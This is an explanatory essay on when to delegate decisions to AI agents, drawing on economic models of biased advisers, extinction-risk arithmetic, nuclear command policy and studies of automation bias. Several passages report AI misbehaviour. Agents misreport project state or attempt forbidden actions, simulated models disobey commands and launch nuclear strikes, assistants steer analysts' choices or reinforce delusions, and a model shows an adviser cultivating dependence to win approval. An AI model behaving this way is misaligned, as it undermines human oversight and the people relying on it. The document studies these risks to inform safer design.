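*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows more than the person making the decision but wants something different. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) works through a simple version. The right action is a number $x$, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the grid company, it could be the fraction of a district's demand to cut this evening. The agent knows $x$ and the engineer doesn't. The agent wants to cut $x+b$, where $b$ is its bias, perhaps because it cares slightly more about stability than the company does. The company's loss is the square of the error, so cutting 0.2 too much is four times as bad as cutting 0.1 too much.

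If the engineer delegates, the error is always $b$ and the loss is $b^2$. If she decides without any information, her best guess is one half, and her average loss is

$$\int_0^1\left(x-\tfrac12\right)^2dx=\tfrac1{12}\approx0.083.$$

Delegating is better as long as $b^2$ is less than 1/12, or the bias is below about 0.29. In this model, an agent whose cuts always exceed the right amount by a quarter of the district still does better than a guess.

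The engineer could instead ask the agent for advice and make the decision herself. But if she took its reports at face value, the agent would report $x+b$ to get the cut it wants. She would expect this and subtract $b$, which would give the agent a reason to exaggerate further. Crawford and Sobel showed that the adviser reveals only which of several ranges $x$ falls in. With a bias of 0.1, there are two ranges, divided at 0.3, and the engineer sets the cut at the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. The boundary is 0.3 because an agent that sees $x=0.3$ wants a cut of 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it gains nothing by misreporting. Her average loss is 0.031, about three times what she would lose by delegating.

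| Bias | Delegate | Delegate with a cap | Ask for advice | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.27 | 0.073 | 0.047 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Once the bias reaches 0.25, advice conveys nothing and the engineer has to guess. Below that, Ottaviani finds that delegating always beats asking for advice. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, proved more generally that a principal does better to delegate than to ask as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. This is because an agent that makes the decision itself uses everything it knows, though with a bias, while an agent advising someone who distrusts it can pass on only part of what it knows.

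The cap in the table forbids the agent to choose anything above $1-b$. With a bias of 0.1, it can't cut more than 90 per cent of the district, which prevents the most extreme cuts and leaves it free otherwise. The cap reduces the loss by $\tfrac43b^3$, so it matters little when the bias is small but much more as the bias grows. This is an economic argument for permissions, though the company has to know the bias to choose the best cap.

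Dessein also found that a principal who keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates outright, unless the conflict is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* reaches the opposite conclusion in a different model, where the veto discourages the agent from proposing poor projects that it would have carried out under outright delegation. The veto is therefore worth having in that model if poor projects are common enough.

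### When the conflict is rare

The argument for delegating a decision rather than asking for advice assumes that the adviser would distort its reports to get the decision it prefers. If an AI system reported its meter readings honestly and was biased only in how it acted on them, the engineer could use the readings to choose the right cut herself and lose nothing. The argument also assumes that the bias is constant and known in advance, but an AI agent might agree with the company on 999 evenings and disagree badly on the next.

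Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, tested delegation to an imperfectly aligned worker in a laboratory. A manager had to choose one of three projects, and only the worker knew which of four states they were in. In three equally likely states, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the manager would earn 120 points from her favourite project and only 10 from the worker's. A manager who maximises her expected points should let the worker choose freely if the probability of this conflict is below 30 per cent. Between 30 and about 48 per cent, she should delegate but forbid the project the worker prefers in the conflict state. Above that, she should give the worker no choice.

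The managers in the experiment often made the decision themselves, relying on the worker's messages. When they did delegate, they imposed tighter restrictions as conflict became more likely. The workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it when interests conflicted. If an AI adviser behaved the same way, the grid company could learn very little from years of honest advice on ordinary evenings about whether to trust the adviser on an evening when their interests conflicted.

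The 30 per cent limit depends on the worst case being mild. If the manager lost 10,000 points in that case instead of receiving 10, and everything else stayed the same, she should give the worker full discretion only if the probability of conflict were below about 0.3 per cent.

### Adding an irreversible loss

A similar loss can be added to Ottaviani's model, which doesn't include one. As an illustration, suppose that delegating also brings a probability $q$ of an irreversible loss $L$, in the same units as the squared error. The expected loss from delegating is now $b^2+qL$, so delegating beats guessing only if

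$$\tfrac1{12}-b^2>qL.$$

With a bias of 0.1 and a probability of one in 10,000, $L$ has to stay below about 733. If guessing costs the company an average of 1 million dollars per decision, delegating saves it 880,000 dollars per decision. That saving is worth a one in 10,000 chance of disaster if the disaster would cost less than 8.8 billion dollars. A regional blackout might cost less than that, but human extinction would cost more.

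Removing the bias completely would raise the limit only from 733 to 833, but halving the probability of disaster would double it. Once the worst case is bad enough, the company gains much more from making disaster less likely than from correcting the agent's everyday judgment.

We should measure $q$ as the *increase* in the probability of disaster due to delegating, because engineers also cause blackouts. If a tired engineer is more likely than the agent to bring down the network, $q$ is negative and the possibility of disaster is a reason to delegate.

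The same reasoning gives a rule for single actions. Suppose an action brings a benefit $B$ if it is right and a loss $L$ if it is wrong, and doing nothing brings neither. An agent with confidence $p$ that the action is right should take it only if

$$pB-(1-p)L>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{L}{B+L}.$$

One way to set the confidence thresholds in a delegation envelope is to compare the harm a mistake would do with the benefit of a success. If the two are equal, the agent needs to be more than 50 per cent confident. The threshold rises to 95 per cent when the harm is 19 times the benefit, and to 99 per cent when it is 99 times. If the harm is a million times the benefit, the agent needs to be more than 99.9999 per cent confident.

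The rule works only if the agent's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a mistake would do the company 99 times as much harm as a success would do good, and the agent acts whenever it is more than 99 per cent confident. If it is right only 95 per cent of the time when it acts, the average action does net harm equal to four times the benefit of a success.

### Accuracy, reach and misalignment

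Managers usually know roughly what their employees want, but nobody knows exactly what an AI system will aim at. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the agent's values as uncertain and weighs them against its accuracy (how close its beliefs are to the truth) and its reach (the options and problems it can access).

In universal delegation, a person, Alice, is willing to let an agent, Bob, make any decision at all for her. Even if Bob shares her values, she has to trust his beliefs completely. Whenever she learns that he expects some quantity to be at least a certain size, she must expect the same. If his values may differ from hers, the condition is stricter. Whenever Alice would prefer one option to another after learning exactly what Bob believes and wants, he must prefer it too. Otherwise he would choose wrongly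 between those two options, and universal delegation includes that choice.

Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. In one example, someone will offer Alice a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. She thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent. Bob's forecast is 60 per cent whenever it is going to rain and 40 per cent whenever it isn't. At 55 cents, Alice would refuse the ticket, but Bob would buy it exactly when it was going to rain. At 90 cents, neither would buy it. Delegating to Bob leaves her no worse off at any price. They would still disagree if she knew his forecast, because she would realise that 60 per cent from Bob means certain rain and would pay 90 cents for a ticket he would refuse.

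Greater accuracy doesn't always make up for misalignment. Suppose a box contains −$5, $3 or $8 with equal probability. Alice's best policy on her own is to always open it, which earns her $2 on average. Bob learns one amount that isn't in the box before he decides. If he wanted what Alice wants, she would earn an average of $2.33 by delegating to him. But half the time he values opening the box $4 too highly, and the other half $3 too little, so delegating would earn her only $1.92 and she should open it herself. Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but they report a much wider gap between delegating and opening the box herself because their total for Bob omits two cases in which he opens a winning box.

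In another example the amounts are −400, 25, 100 and 225 dollars. The average is negative, so Alice on her own would never open the box. Bob can again rule out one amount, but he judges sums of money by their square roots, so for him the pain of losing 400 dollars is only a third greater than the pleasure of gaining 225. He therefore gives the worst outcome too little weight and sometimes opens a box that contains it. Even so, Alice would earn about 23 dollars per box by delegating to him, compared with about 29 if he shared her values.

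Herrmann and colleagues say that delegating is still worthwhile if Bob charges 50 dollars. That is true under their scoring method, but the method counts every loss Bob avoids in his favor, and his fee makes those losses bigger. In dollar terms, the fee would leave Alice about 2 dollars per box worse off than if she had never opened any, even if she paid it only for the boxes Bob opened. Delegating to a misaligned agent can be worthwhile, but the benefit may be small.

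One example isolates the effect of reach, meaning the options an agent has, by giving Alice and Bob the same beliefs, values and judgment. Alice has access to three boxes, which earn her an average of 67 cents each. Bob has access to two more, both good, and his average is $1.90. Alice should delegate to him even though he is no wiser than she is. But the extra boxes could also have been terrible. Similarly, a grid agent with access to batteries and power stations has more ways to prevent or cause a blackout than one that can only cut off districts.

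The framework assumes that both parties maximise expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that real AI systems may not, since their preferences can be inconsistent or change with the context. They argue that opaque systems would only make universal delegation harder to justify. That seems right, but opacity also makes it harder to justify delegating in one context, because the company needs to know what decisions the agent will face and how it will handle them. A storm can change the context without anyone redefining the agent's job.

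### When to take a task back

A company can also reconsider whether to delegate after work has begun. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models a project that switches between two modes. In one, a human directs the work with help from an AI system and decides how much effort to spend checking it. In the other, the AI system works alone, which is cheaper.

The decision depends on how much time has passed, how well the project is going, who is in charge, and the history of recent incidents. Incidents are of two types. The AI system may misrepresent the state of the project, for example by reporting that a setup step is missing when it isn't. Or it may attempt something it can't or mustn't do. Yan and colleagues assume that each incident makes further incidents more likely for a while. In a simplified version with one type, the expected rate of incidents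 at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t)=\mu+\sum_{t_i<t}a\,e^{-\beta(t-t_i)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the ordinary rate, $t_i$ is the time of a past incident, $a$ is how much each incident adds to the rate, and $\beta$ is how fast that addition fades. Suppose the ordinary rate is 0.1 an hour and each incident adds 0.4, an amount that halves every hour. Just after the second of two incidents an hour apart, the rate is 0.7. Four hours later it has fallen to about 0.14. Two projects of equal quality can therefore need different treatment if one of them has just gone wrong twice.

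In Yan and colleagues' model, the supervisor chooses how urgently to seek a human takeover, and the switch then happens at a random time. At a rate of six switches an hour, the average wait is ten minutes, and the chance that a human takes over within two minutes is only about 18 per cent. This may reasonably describe a manager reallocating staff, but it doesn't help an engineer who has two minutes to intervene. Yan and colleagues say that critical incidents may need an immediate override, which their model leaves out.

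Yan and colleagues tested one part of the model on real data, the claim that past incidents help to predict later ones. The first dataset had 163 sessions in which AI agents wrote software. They tested the model on 78 sessions that were not used to fit it, which contained 52 incidents. The second dataset had 950 runs of a benchmark, with 9,017 decisions and 270 failures. In both, a model that took past incidents into account predicted better than one that didn't. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They had selected the coding sessions, the labels were provisional, and they had explored different versions of the model before settling on the larger test.

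Better prediction doesn't show that one error causes the next. Some sessions may be harder in ways that the comparison model misses, and an agent would then make several mistakes even if none affected the others. Yan and colleagues cite an experiment that gives better evidence of causation. When researchers planted errors in a model's earlier steps, its later steps became less accurate. This didn't happen with versions that could think before answering, so the effect may be weaker in newer systems.

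The data also don't show whether human checking prevents incidents or whether switching improves results. Yan and colleagues studied those questions only in a simulation that assumed checking works. There, their learned policy did better than keeping either the human or the AI system permanently in charge, but it was very sensitive to the cost of labour. When the fixed cost of human operation rose from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal level, the share of time under human control fell from 76 to 14 per cent in runs that began with the AI system in charge. Incidents became more frequent and the final quality fell. A company using this method would need to be sure it had priced incidents correctly, because if it priced them too low relative to staff, the policy would leave the AI system in charge too often.

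The model also assumes that people notice incidents promptly, but the Indian organisations whose records AI agents read in 2026 noticed nothing. It treats earlier incidents as warnings, but a warning comes too late if the first serious incident is irreversible.

### Are the probabilities knowable at existential stakes?

All these methods require an estimate of the probability of disaster. A company can estimate the rate of frequent failures by counting them. But if it sees no failures in $n$ independent trials, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. To establish a rate below one in 10,000, the grid company would need about 30,000 emergencies without a disaster, which would take 577 years at one emergency a week. A simulator could run that many in an afternoon, but only the kinds of emergency its designers had thought of.

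Human extinction has never happened, so its probability can't be estimated by counting past cases. Critch and Krueger give a rough estimate for natural causes using Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the probability of events that have not yet occurred. Humanity has survived the last 100 centuries, so the rule gives a 1/102 chance of extinction in the next one, or about 1 per cent. This method can't produce a lower figure from a record of that length. The record is also biased, because nobody would be around to record an extinction. There is no record at all for AI that humanity could not stop.

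One way to estimate the risk is to ask experts. Critch and Krueger cite a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers about AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that its long-run effect would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. Respondents disagreed widely about when such AI would arrive, and their answers concerned AI as a whole. A company deciding whether to connect another AI agent to a power station needs to know how much that would add to the risk, which the survey did not measure.

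Some probabilities are still more reasonable than others, and people can often rank two risks without being able to put a number on either. For example, someone who knows that an agent can't reach equipment outside one building has good reason to think it less dangerous than an agent connected to every grid in Europe.

### Does expected value break down?

Suppose a delegation would save one life for certain, and its only downside is a tiny chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The delegation isn't worth it if that chance is one in a billion, because the expected number of deaths is eight, but it is worth it if the chance is one in a trillion, because the expected number is 0.008. No evidence could distinguish those two probabilities, so the result of the calculation depends on a number that somebody made up.

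If we count future generations, the loss from extinction is far greater than eight billion lives, and even smaller probabilities are enough to decide whether to delegate. If the loss is infinite, any chance of extinction, however small, makes the expected loss infinite. Refusing to delegate also leaves some chance of extinction, so both options have an infinite expected loss and the calculation can't be used to choose between them.

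One approach is to set a maximum acceptable increase in extinction risk and reject any delegation that would exceed it. This avoids having to assign a value to humanity's survival, but it still requires an estimate of the risk. The maximum also has to apply to all delegations combined, because risks that are acceptable individually can add up to more than the maximum.

A more modest response is to compare designs instead of totals. If the grid agent works just as well with its limits enforced in separate equipment, the company should enforce them there. The company doesn't have to estimate the probability of catastrophe to decide this, only judge that the limits make catastrophe less likely. This approach settles fewer questions, and it doesn't help when the safer design is also much less useful.

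### What refusing to delegate costs

Refusing to delegate also carries risk, because a world without powerful AI still faces other existential threats. Critch and Krueger expect that if humanity dies out this century, human activity will almost certainly be the cause, and they mention bioterrorism, climate change and nuclear winter as well as AI. They also point out that safe and powerful AI could reduce existential risk by automating many of the measures that prevent other catastrophes.

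When extinction is on both sides of the comparison, its size cancels out. Let $r$ be the chance of extinction from other causes, $f$ the fraction of it that AI would remove, and $q$ the chance of extinction that AI would add. If survival is all that matters, delegating is better when

$$fr>q.$$

Suppose other causes have a one in 1,000 chance of ending humanity this century, and delegating to AI would halve that chance. Delegating is then worthwhile if the AI itself adds an extinction risk of less than one in 2,000. This calculation doesn't depend on how many lives would be lost in an extinction, but it does require three probabilities that nobody knows: the risk from other causes without AI's help, the same risk with its help, and the risk AI would add.

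People can also wait before delegating to AI. Suppose that ten years of research would reduce the danger from AI from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. If the other risks are spread evenly over the century, ten years without AI's protection adds a one in 20,000 chance of extinction, while the research reduces the risk by ten times that amount. But if the other risks came to one in ten over the century, a ten-year delay would add a one in 200 chance, and waiting would be the more dangerous choice. Much of the disagreement about whether to slow down comes from different guesses about how dangerous the world would be without AI.

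Refusing to delegate can also harm people by delaying the benefits of AI, which Critch and Krueger say might include relief from poverty, automated medical research and faster development of clean energy. People who die of a disease that AI could have cured lose as much as people who die in a blackout that AI caused. But humanity as a whole can usually recover from a delay in these benefits, and it cannot recover from extinction.

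### Why not build only systems that people can stop?

Critch and Krueger suggest building highly beneficial AI that isn't prepotent. Being able to stop a system is very valuable, because people can then try it and learn from the result. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of producing a benefit of 1 every year and a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 20 every year. If nobody can stop it, the expected loss is 1.1 a year, and nobody should switch it on. If people can switch it off after the first year, they accept that expected loss only once and keep the system only if it turned out well. The expected gain over ten years is then 7.

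The system is the same in both cases, but with an off switch, people don't have to know in advance whether it is aligned. Herrmann and colleagues similarly suggest that people could learn when to delegate by trial and error, but that this works less well as the stakes rise. Trial and error also requires the harm to become apparent within the year and to leave people able to act on it.

The suggestion is hard to follow because not everyone can tell which systems are prepotent. A system can become unstoppable after its release, so a developer who wants to avoid prepotence has to stay well short of it and keep checking, and competition may not leave enough time for that. Some benefits, such as permanent enforcement of a ban on dangerous AI, may also require an unstoppable system. But most of the benefits that Critch and Krueger list don't seem to. For example, a system can help design a vaccine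 or a better solar panel while people keep the ability to switch it off.

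## Does keeping the final decision with a human keep humans in control?

Many people favour letting AI systems advise on anything and act on most things, while a person makes the gravest decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, which cannot be undone. This leaves formal authority, the right to decide, where it is today. But the person may still decide very little if an AI system has selected the information and options in front of her.

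### What governments have promised about nuclear weapons

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. Russia joined neither statement. In December 2024 the US Congress used its annual defence act to set a policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action.

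A government could abandon any of these policies, and outsiders would find it hard to tell. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts AI with the missiles covered by a Cold War treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has a comparable test for AI. An inspector might confirm that a launch requires a president's order without learning whether the president ever considers anything except the software's recommendation.

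Nuclear agreements in general have also weakened. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory, think it may be too early for binding arms control for military AI, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. As an alternative, they point to confidence-building measures, in which rivals tell each other more about their systems without agreeing on limits.

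The US military plans to use AI in the steps that lead up to a decision. Its strategy for connecting all its forces relies on AI to collect, organise and analyse information at increasing speed, and one of the strategy's five priorities is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications with the rest of the network. This is compatible with a promise that a human will decide, but a president who relies on such a system during an attack might know only what the software had selected as important.

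### The case for automatic retaliation

Some strategists think that waiting for a human decision is dangerous. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in a 2019 article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, that faster and stealthier missiles might leave a president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and give the order. An enemy that expected to kill the country's leaders before they could respond might be tempted to strike first. Lowther and McGiffin therefore proposed an AI-based system that would automatically carry out responses the leaders had chosen in advance.

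The main objection is that the system might respond to an attack that isn't happening. In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would begin a nuclear war with only five, and he reported the warning as a false alarm. He was right, and the satellites had registered reflected sunlight as missile launches.

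Real attacks are so rare that most alarms are likely to be false. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 and the yearly chance of a convincing false alarm is one in 20. False alarms would then outnumber real attacks by 50 to one, and a system that retaliated after every alarm would be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Choosing the response in advance doesn't solve this problem, because leaders would also have to specify in advance how to recognise every false alarm.

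A country can also deter a first strike by making sure that some of its weapons would survive one, for example on hidden submarines. Its leaders can then wait to find out whether an alarm is real. This reply is much less convincing for a country with few weapons that would survive, and such countries also have the most reason to automate.

Simulations give another reason for caution. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders. All five escalated conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, though peaceful actions were more common. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes. Developers have since replaced these models, and a model may behave differently when the weapons are real. Still, the results don't support the idea that an AI system would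 be calmer than a president.

Petrov prevented a possible disaster by doubting the machine for a reason that did not come from the machine. A human decision protects people only if the person making it can also find independent reasons to doubt the machine.

### How a reserved decision can pass to the machine

Campaigners against autonomous weapons use the phrase "meaningful human control" to mean more than having a human press the button. Governments have never agreed on a definition, but most versions require the person to understand the situation, have time to think about it and be able to refuse.

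An AI system can gain real authority by choosing which options people see, as Park argued about company managers. A president who sees three possible responses to an attack may never learn that the system considered a fourth.

Trust can have a similar effect. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, by following its advice against other evidence or missing a problem that it didn't flag. Expertise doesn't reliably prevent this. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professional readers of mammograms worked with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used the software. In another study, estate agents valued properties after seeing listing prices that the researchers had manipulated. The prices influenced the agents as much as they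 influenced undergraduates, but unlike the students, most of the agents denied being influenced.

An approver can also receive too many requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that when a task takes dozens of actions, users sometimes stop paying attention to the repeated prompts for approval. According to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), even non-technical employees there would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that overwhelmed reviewers have to choose between approving work without checking it and giving the review to more AI agents.

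Nuclear decisions are rare, so a president's main difficulty is time. A missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States. In that time, officers have to detect it, confirm the warning and brief the president, and the forces need time to carry out any order. She may have a few minutes to decide, which is not enough time to investigate a recommendation herself.

### Who takes the blame

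A person who approves a decision under these conditions may still be held responsible for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a human who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In Elish's analogy, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

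In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, but did not charge the company. The driver bore some responsibility because she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had designed her job, and watching a car drive itself for hours makes inattention likely.

The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* describes a "responsibility gap", in which no human is clearly responsible for a harm. Requiring a human signature closes this gap because investigators can then identify someone to hold responsible. But it can do so without giving the signatory any more control, which creates a moral crumple zone, where a person is blamed for a harm they had little power to prevent. A company or government that can blame the signatory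 also has less reason to improve the system.

### A trial with 50 analysts

People who reserve decisions for humans usually assume that an expert will notice when an AI system is steering her. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial that tested this assumption. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for a realistic statistical analysis. They had to judge whether a fictional advice programme for farmers worked and whether to expand it. To do so, they made four choices about method, including how to measure productivity and which farms to count.

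Each choice had two reasonable options, and the researchers secretly instructed each agent to favour one of them, chosen at random. The agents had to argue for that option without distorting the data and drop it if the evidence went against it, according to *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, an account of the study by the Romanian news agency Mediafax.

On average, the analysts chose their agent's favoured option 86 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 81 per cent for which farms to count to 92 per cent for the measure of productivity, as Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report, records. Analysts who ignored their agents would have matched them about half the time by chance. Suppose that the agents settled a fraction $d$ of the choices outright and the analysts made the rest independently. The expected rate of agreement would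 be

$$d+\frac{1-d}{2},$$

which equals 0.86 when $d$ is 0.72. On this simple reading, the agents settled nearly three-quarters of the choices.

Some analysts had stated a preference before hearing the agent's case. They switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6 per cent of the time when it agreed. If agents disagreed with them in half the cases, these analysts chose the agent's option about 77 per cent of the time. The agents must therefore have influenced the remaining analysts even more, presumably because many of them had no view to defend.

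When the analysts explained their decisions afterwards, 77 per cent used at least one argument that the agent had made, sometimes in nearly the same words, but only 15 per cent explicitly credited the agent. Just over half thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agents had influenced these analysts about as much as those who acknowledged the agent's leading role. Approvers' own accounts are therefore a poor test of whether they made up their own minds.

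The trial does not show that the analysts decided badly. Both options were always reasonable, so an analyst could follow a good argument without giving up her independence. The researchers also tested only one task, and they deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, so the agents' influence in everyday use may be weaker.

The effect on the final recommendation was smaller too. When the agent favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54 per cent of analysts recommended it, compared with 36 per cent when the agent favoured something else. According to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, this difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.037, with 0.05 as the usual cut-off), but not in the main analysis, which accounted for differences between participants (p = 0.069). At this stage the analysts had a calculated result to compare with a fixed threshold.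 Such a comparison may be a useful safeguard, though the agents may already have affected the result through the earlier choices about method.

Other experiments tested how people respond to wrong advice. TecnoAndroid describes five, by the Italian researcher Walter Quattrociocchi and two colleagues, with 3,132 participants in total. Participants answered difficult questions and could always say "I don't know". The AI's suggestions were deliberately false. People who saw the suggestions said "I don't know" far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence almost doubled. Paying people for correct answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

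These participants were answering questions under laboratory conditions, whereas a president has human advisers. Those advisers may disagree with the software, but they may also be using it themselves.

### How often people give up their judgment in ordinary use

The analysts in the trial typically worked with their agent for about an hour. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of lost judgment in 1.5 million real conversations between consumers and Claude, using software that classifies conversations while protecting users' privacy.

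On one definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not truly her own, or her actions conflict with her values. Deferring to an AI system doesn't count as disempowerment in itself. Losing a skill counts only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, judge it for herself or act on her values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she uses GPS is not disempowered in this sense.

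The most common kind of severe case, a serious risk that the conversation would distort the user's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Rates were much higher in conversations about personal subjects such as relationships. In some conversations, the assistant confirmed users' elaborate beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word. A few users later regretted sending them, and one said of their message, "it wasn't me".

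Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. The number of people harmed could be lower, since many users ignore bad advice, or higher, since one transcript can't show an effect that builds over months. A rate below one in 1,000 could still affect many people if millions use the service.

Sharma and colleagues also found that, in conversations users had submitted with feedback, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They don't know why, and the kind of user who submits feedback may have changed. Users gave the conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers who train assistants to earn approval may therefore unintentionally reward them for encouraging people to give up their own judgment.

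The study provides little direct evidence about generals or grid engineers, who use different systems for different purposes. Its rates also can't be compared with the trial's 86 per cent, which measured how often people followed a favoured option. Sharma and colleagues instead looked for signs that following an assistant could harm someone.

### How an adviser could gain control

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models what could happen if people's approval rewards an AI system for making them dependent. Oberman criticizes an old proposal to make AI safe by letting it answer questions but giving it no way to act. The weakness is that people act on the answers. In his example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she follows every turn and couldn't find the route alone.

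In the model, $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. The rest of the time she does what she would have done anyway. If $\varepsilon$ is 0, the adviser has no influence, and if it is 1, the adviser in effect acts through her. After each exchange, her reliance changes according to

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\varepsilon_t+\eta(1-\varepsilon_t),$$

where $\eta$ is how strongly the message encourages reliance and $\delta$ is how quickly reliance fades. Flattering or engaging messages have a high $\eta$. The factor $1-\varepsilon_t$ makes each gain smaller as the person becomes more reliant.

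The adviser's reward is the user's approval. In each round it can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that makes the user rely on it more. The second option gets somewhat less approval now but more later, because Oberman assumes that people who rely on an adviser question its answers less and rate them higher.

In his example, a message that builds reliance costs 0.1 units of approval and raises a new user's reliance by 0.01. Each 0.01 of reliance earns 0.01 extra units in every later round, and the adviser values each round 5 per cent less than the one before. If the user's reliance resets to zero after 15 rounds, the extra approval from one such message in the first round is worth

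$$0.01\,(0.95+0.95^2+\cdots+0.95^{14})\approx0.097.$$

That is less than the adviser would lose by building reliance, so it always gives the most helpful answer. In a session of 16 rounds, the extra approval is worth about 0.102, which is more than the loss, so the adviser does better by building reliance.

The incentive changes suddenly, but the harm at that point is tiny. In a 16-round session, only the first message is worth using to build reliance, and the user ends up following the advice 1 per cent of the time. If nothing ever resets her reliance, the adviser builds it for 64 rounds and stops when she follows the advice about 47 per cent of the time. Oberman supposes that she values a hard task and would always choose it if left alone, but the advice directs her to an easier one. She could then be sure of doing the hard task only 53 per cent of the time.

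A safety check at launch would miss this. It might correctly find that users hardly rely on the adviser, but later conversations would increase that reliance. Two other safeguards work better in the model. Regular resets remove the adviser's incentive to build reliance if they are frequent enough. An enforced cap on $\varepsilon$ limits how much more control the person can lose once it is in place.

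A cap guarantees little unless it is very low. With the same discounting, a cap of 1 per cent guarantees that someone who sticks to her own best plan loses at most a fifth of the total value she could obtain, but a cap of 5 per cent or more guarantees nothing. Neither safeguard reverses harm that has already happened. If a power company has sold its backup generators on an AI system's advice, limiting the system's future influence won't replace them.

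Oberman's results depend on several assumptions:

- **Reliance earns approval.** If users who rely on an adviser don't rate it more highly, building reliance never pays. Sharma and colleagues' data on thumbs-up ratings are consistent with the assumption but don't establish it, because users may like those conversations for other reasons.
- **The adviser aims for approval over a long period.** A developer could reward it for advice that independent experts later judge to be correct, or train it to care only about the current answer. The incentive in the model would then disappear, though people might come to rely on good advice anyway.
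- **Reliance fades slowly.** In the numerical example it doesn't fade at all. If it faded by 5 per cent a round, the same adviser would never find it worthwhile to build reliance.
- **Advice works only through obedience.** The person either follows the advice or acts as if she had never heard it. Real people also use advice to form their own plans, as a driver does who infers from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead.
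- **The adviser can recommend anything the person could do.** Without this condition, more influence doesn't always give the adviser more power.

The assumption about obedience is the hardest to reconcile with the analysts' behaviour, because many of them adopted the agent's arguments as their own and the model leaves out that kind of influence. Such influence could make people better informed, or it could let an adviser sway them even when they believe they are deciding independently. The model also measures a person's control by what she could still secure under the most harmful advice possible, so a helpful adviser can reduce her control while improving her life. Sharma and colleagues might not consider Oberman's driver disempowered as long as she reaches the places she wants to go.

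The model is a proof that an adviser with no power to act can have an incentive to acquire influence. Nobody has measured its parameters in real use. It also leaves out the possibility that advice changes what people want.

### Making the human decision a real one

An institution could deliberately slow its approvers down by requiring an engineer to write down her own choice before she sees the agent's, or by making the agent argue for both options. The trial offers some support for the first idea, because analysts with an earlier preference seem to have followed their agents less often. But the researchers didn't assign people to have preferences, and those who had one still switched to the agent's choice in most disagreements. Quattrociocchi's experiments also suggest that telling people to be careful, or even paying them to be, may not be enough. In a nuclear emergency, there would be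 only minutes for any added step.

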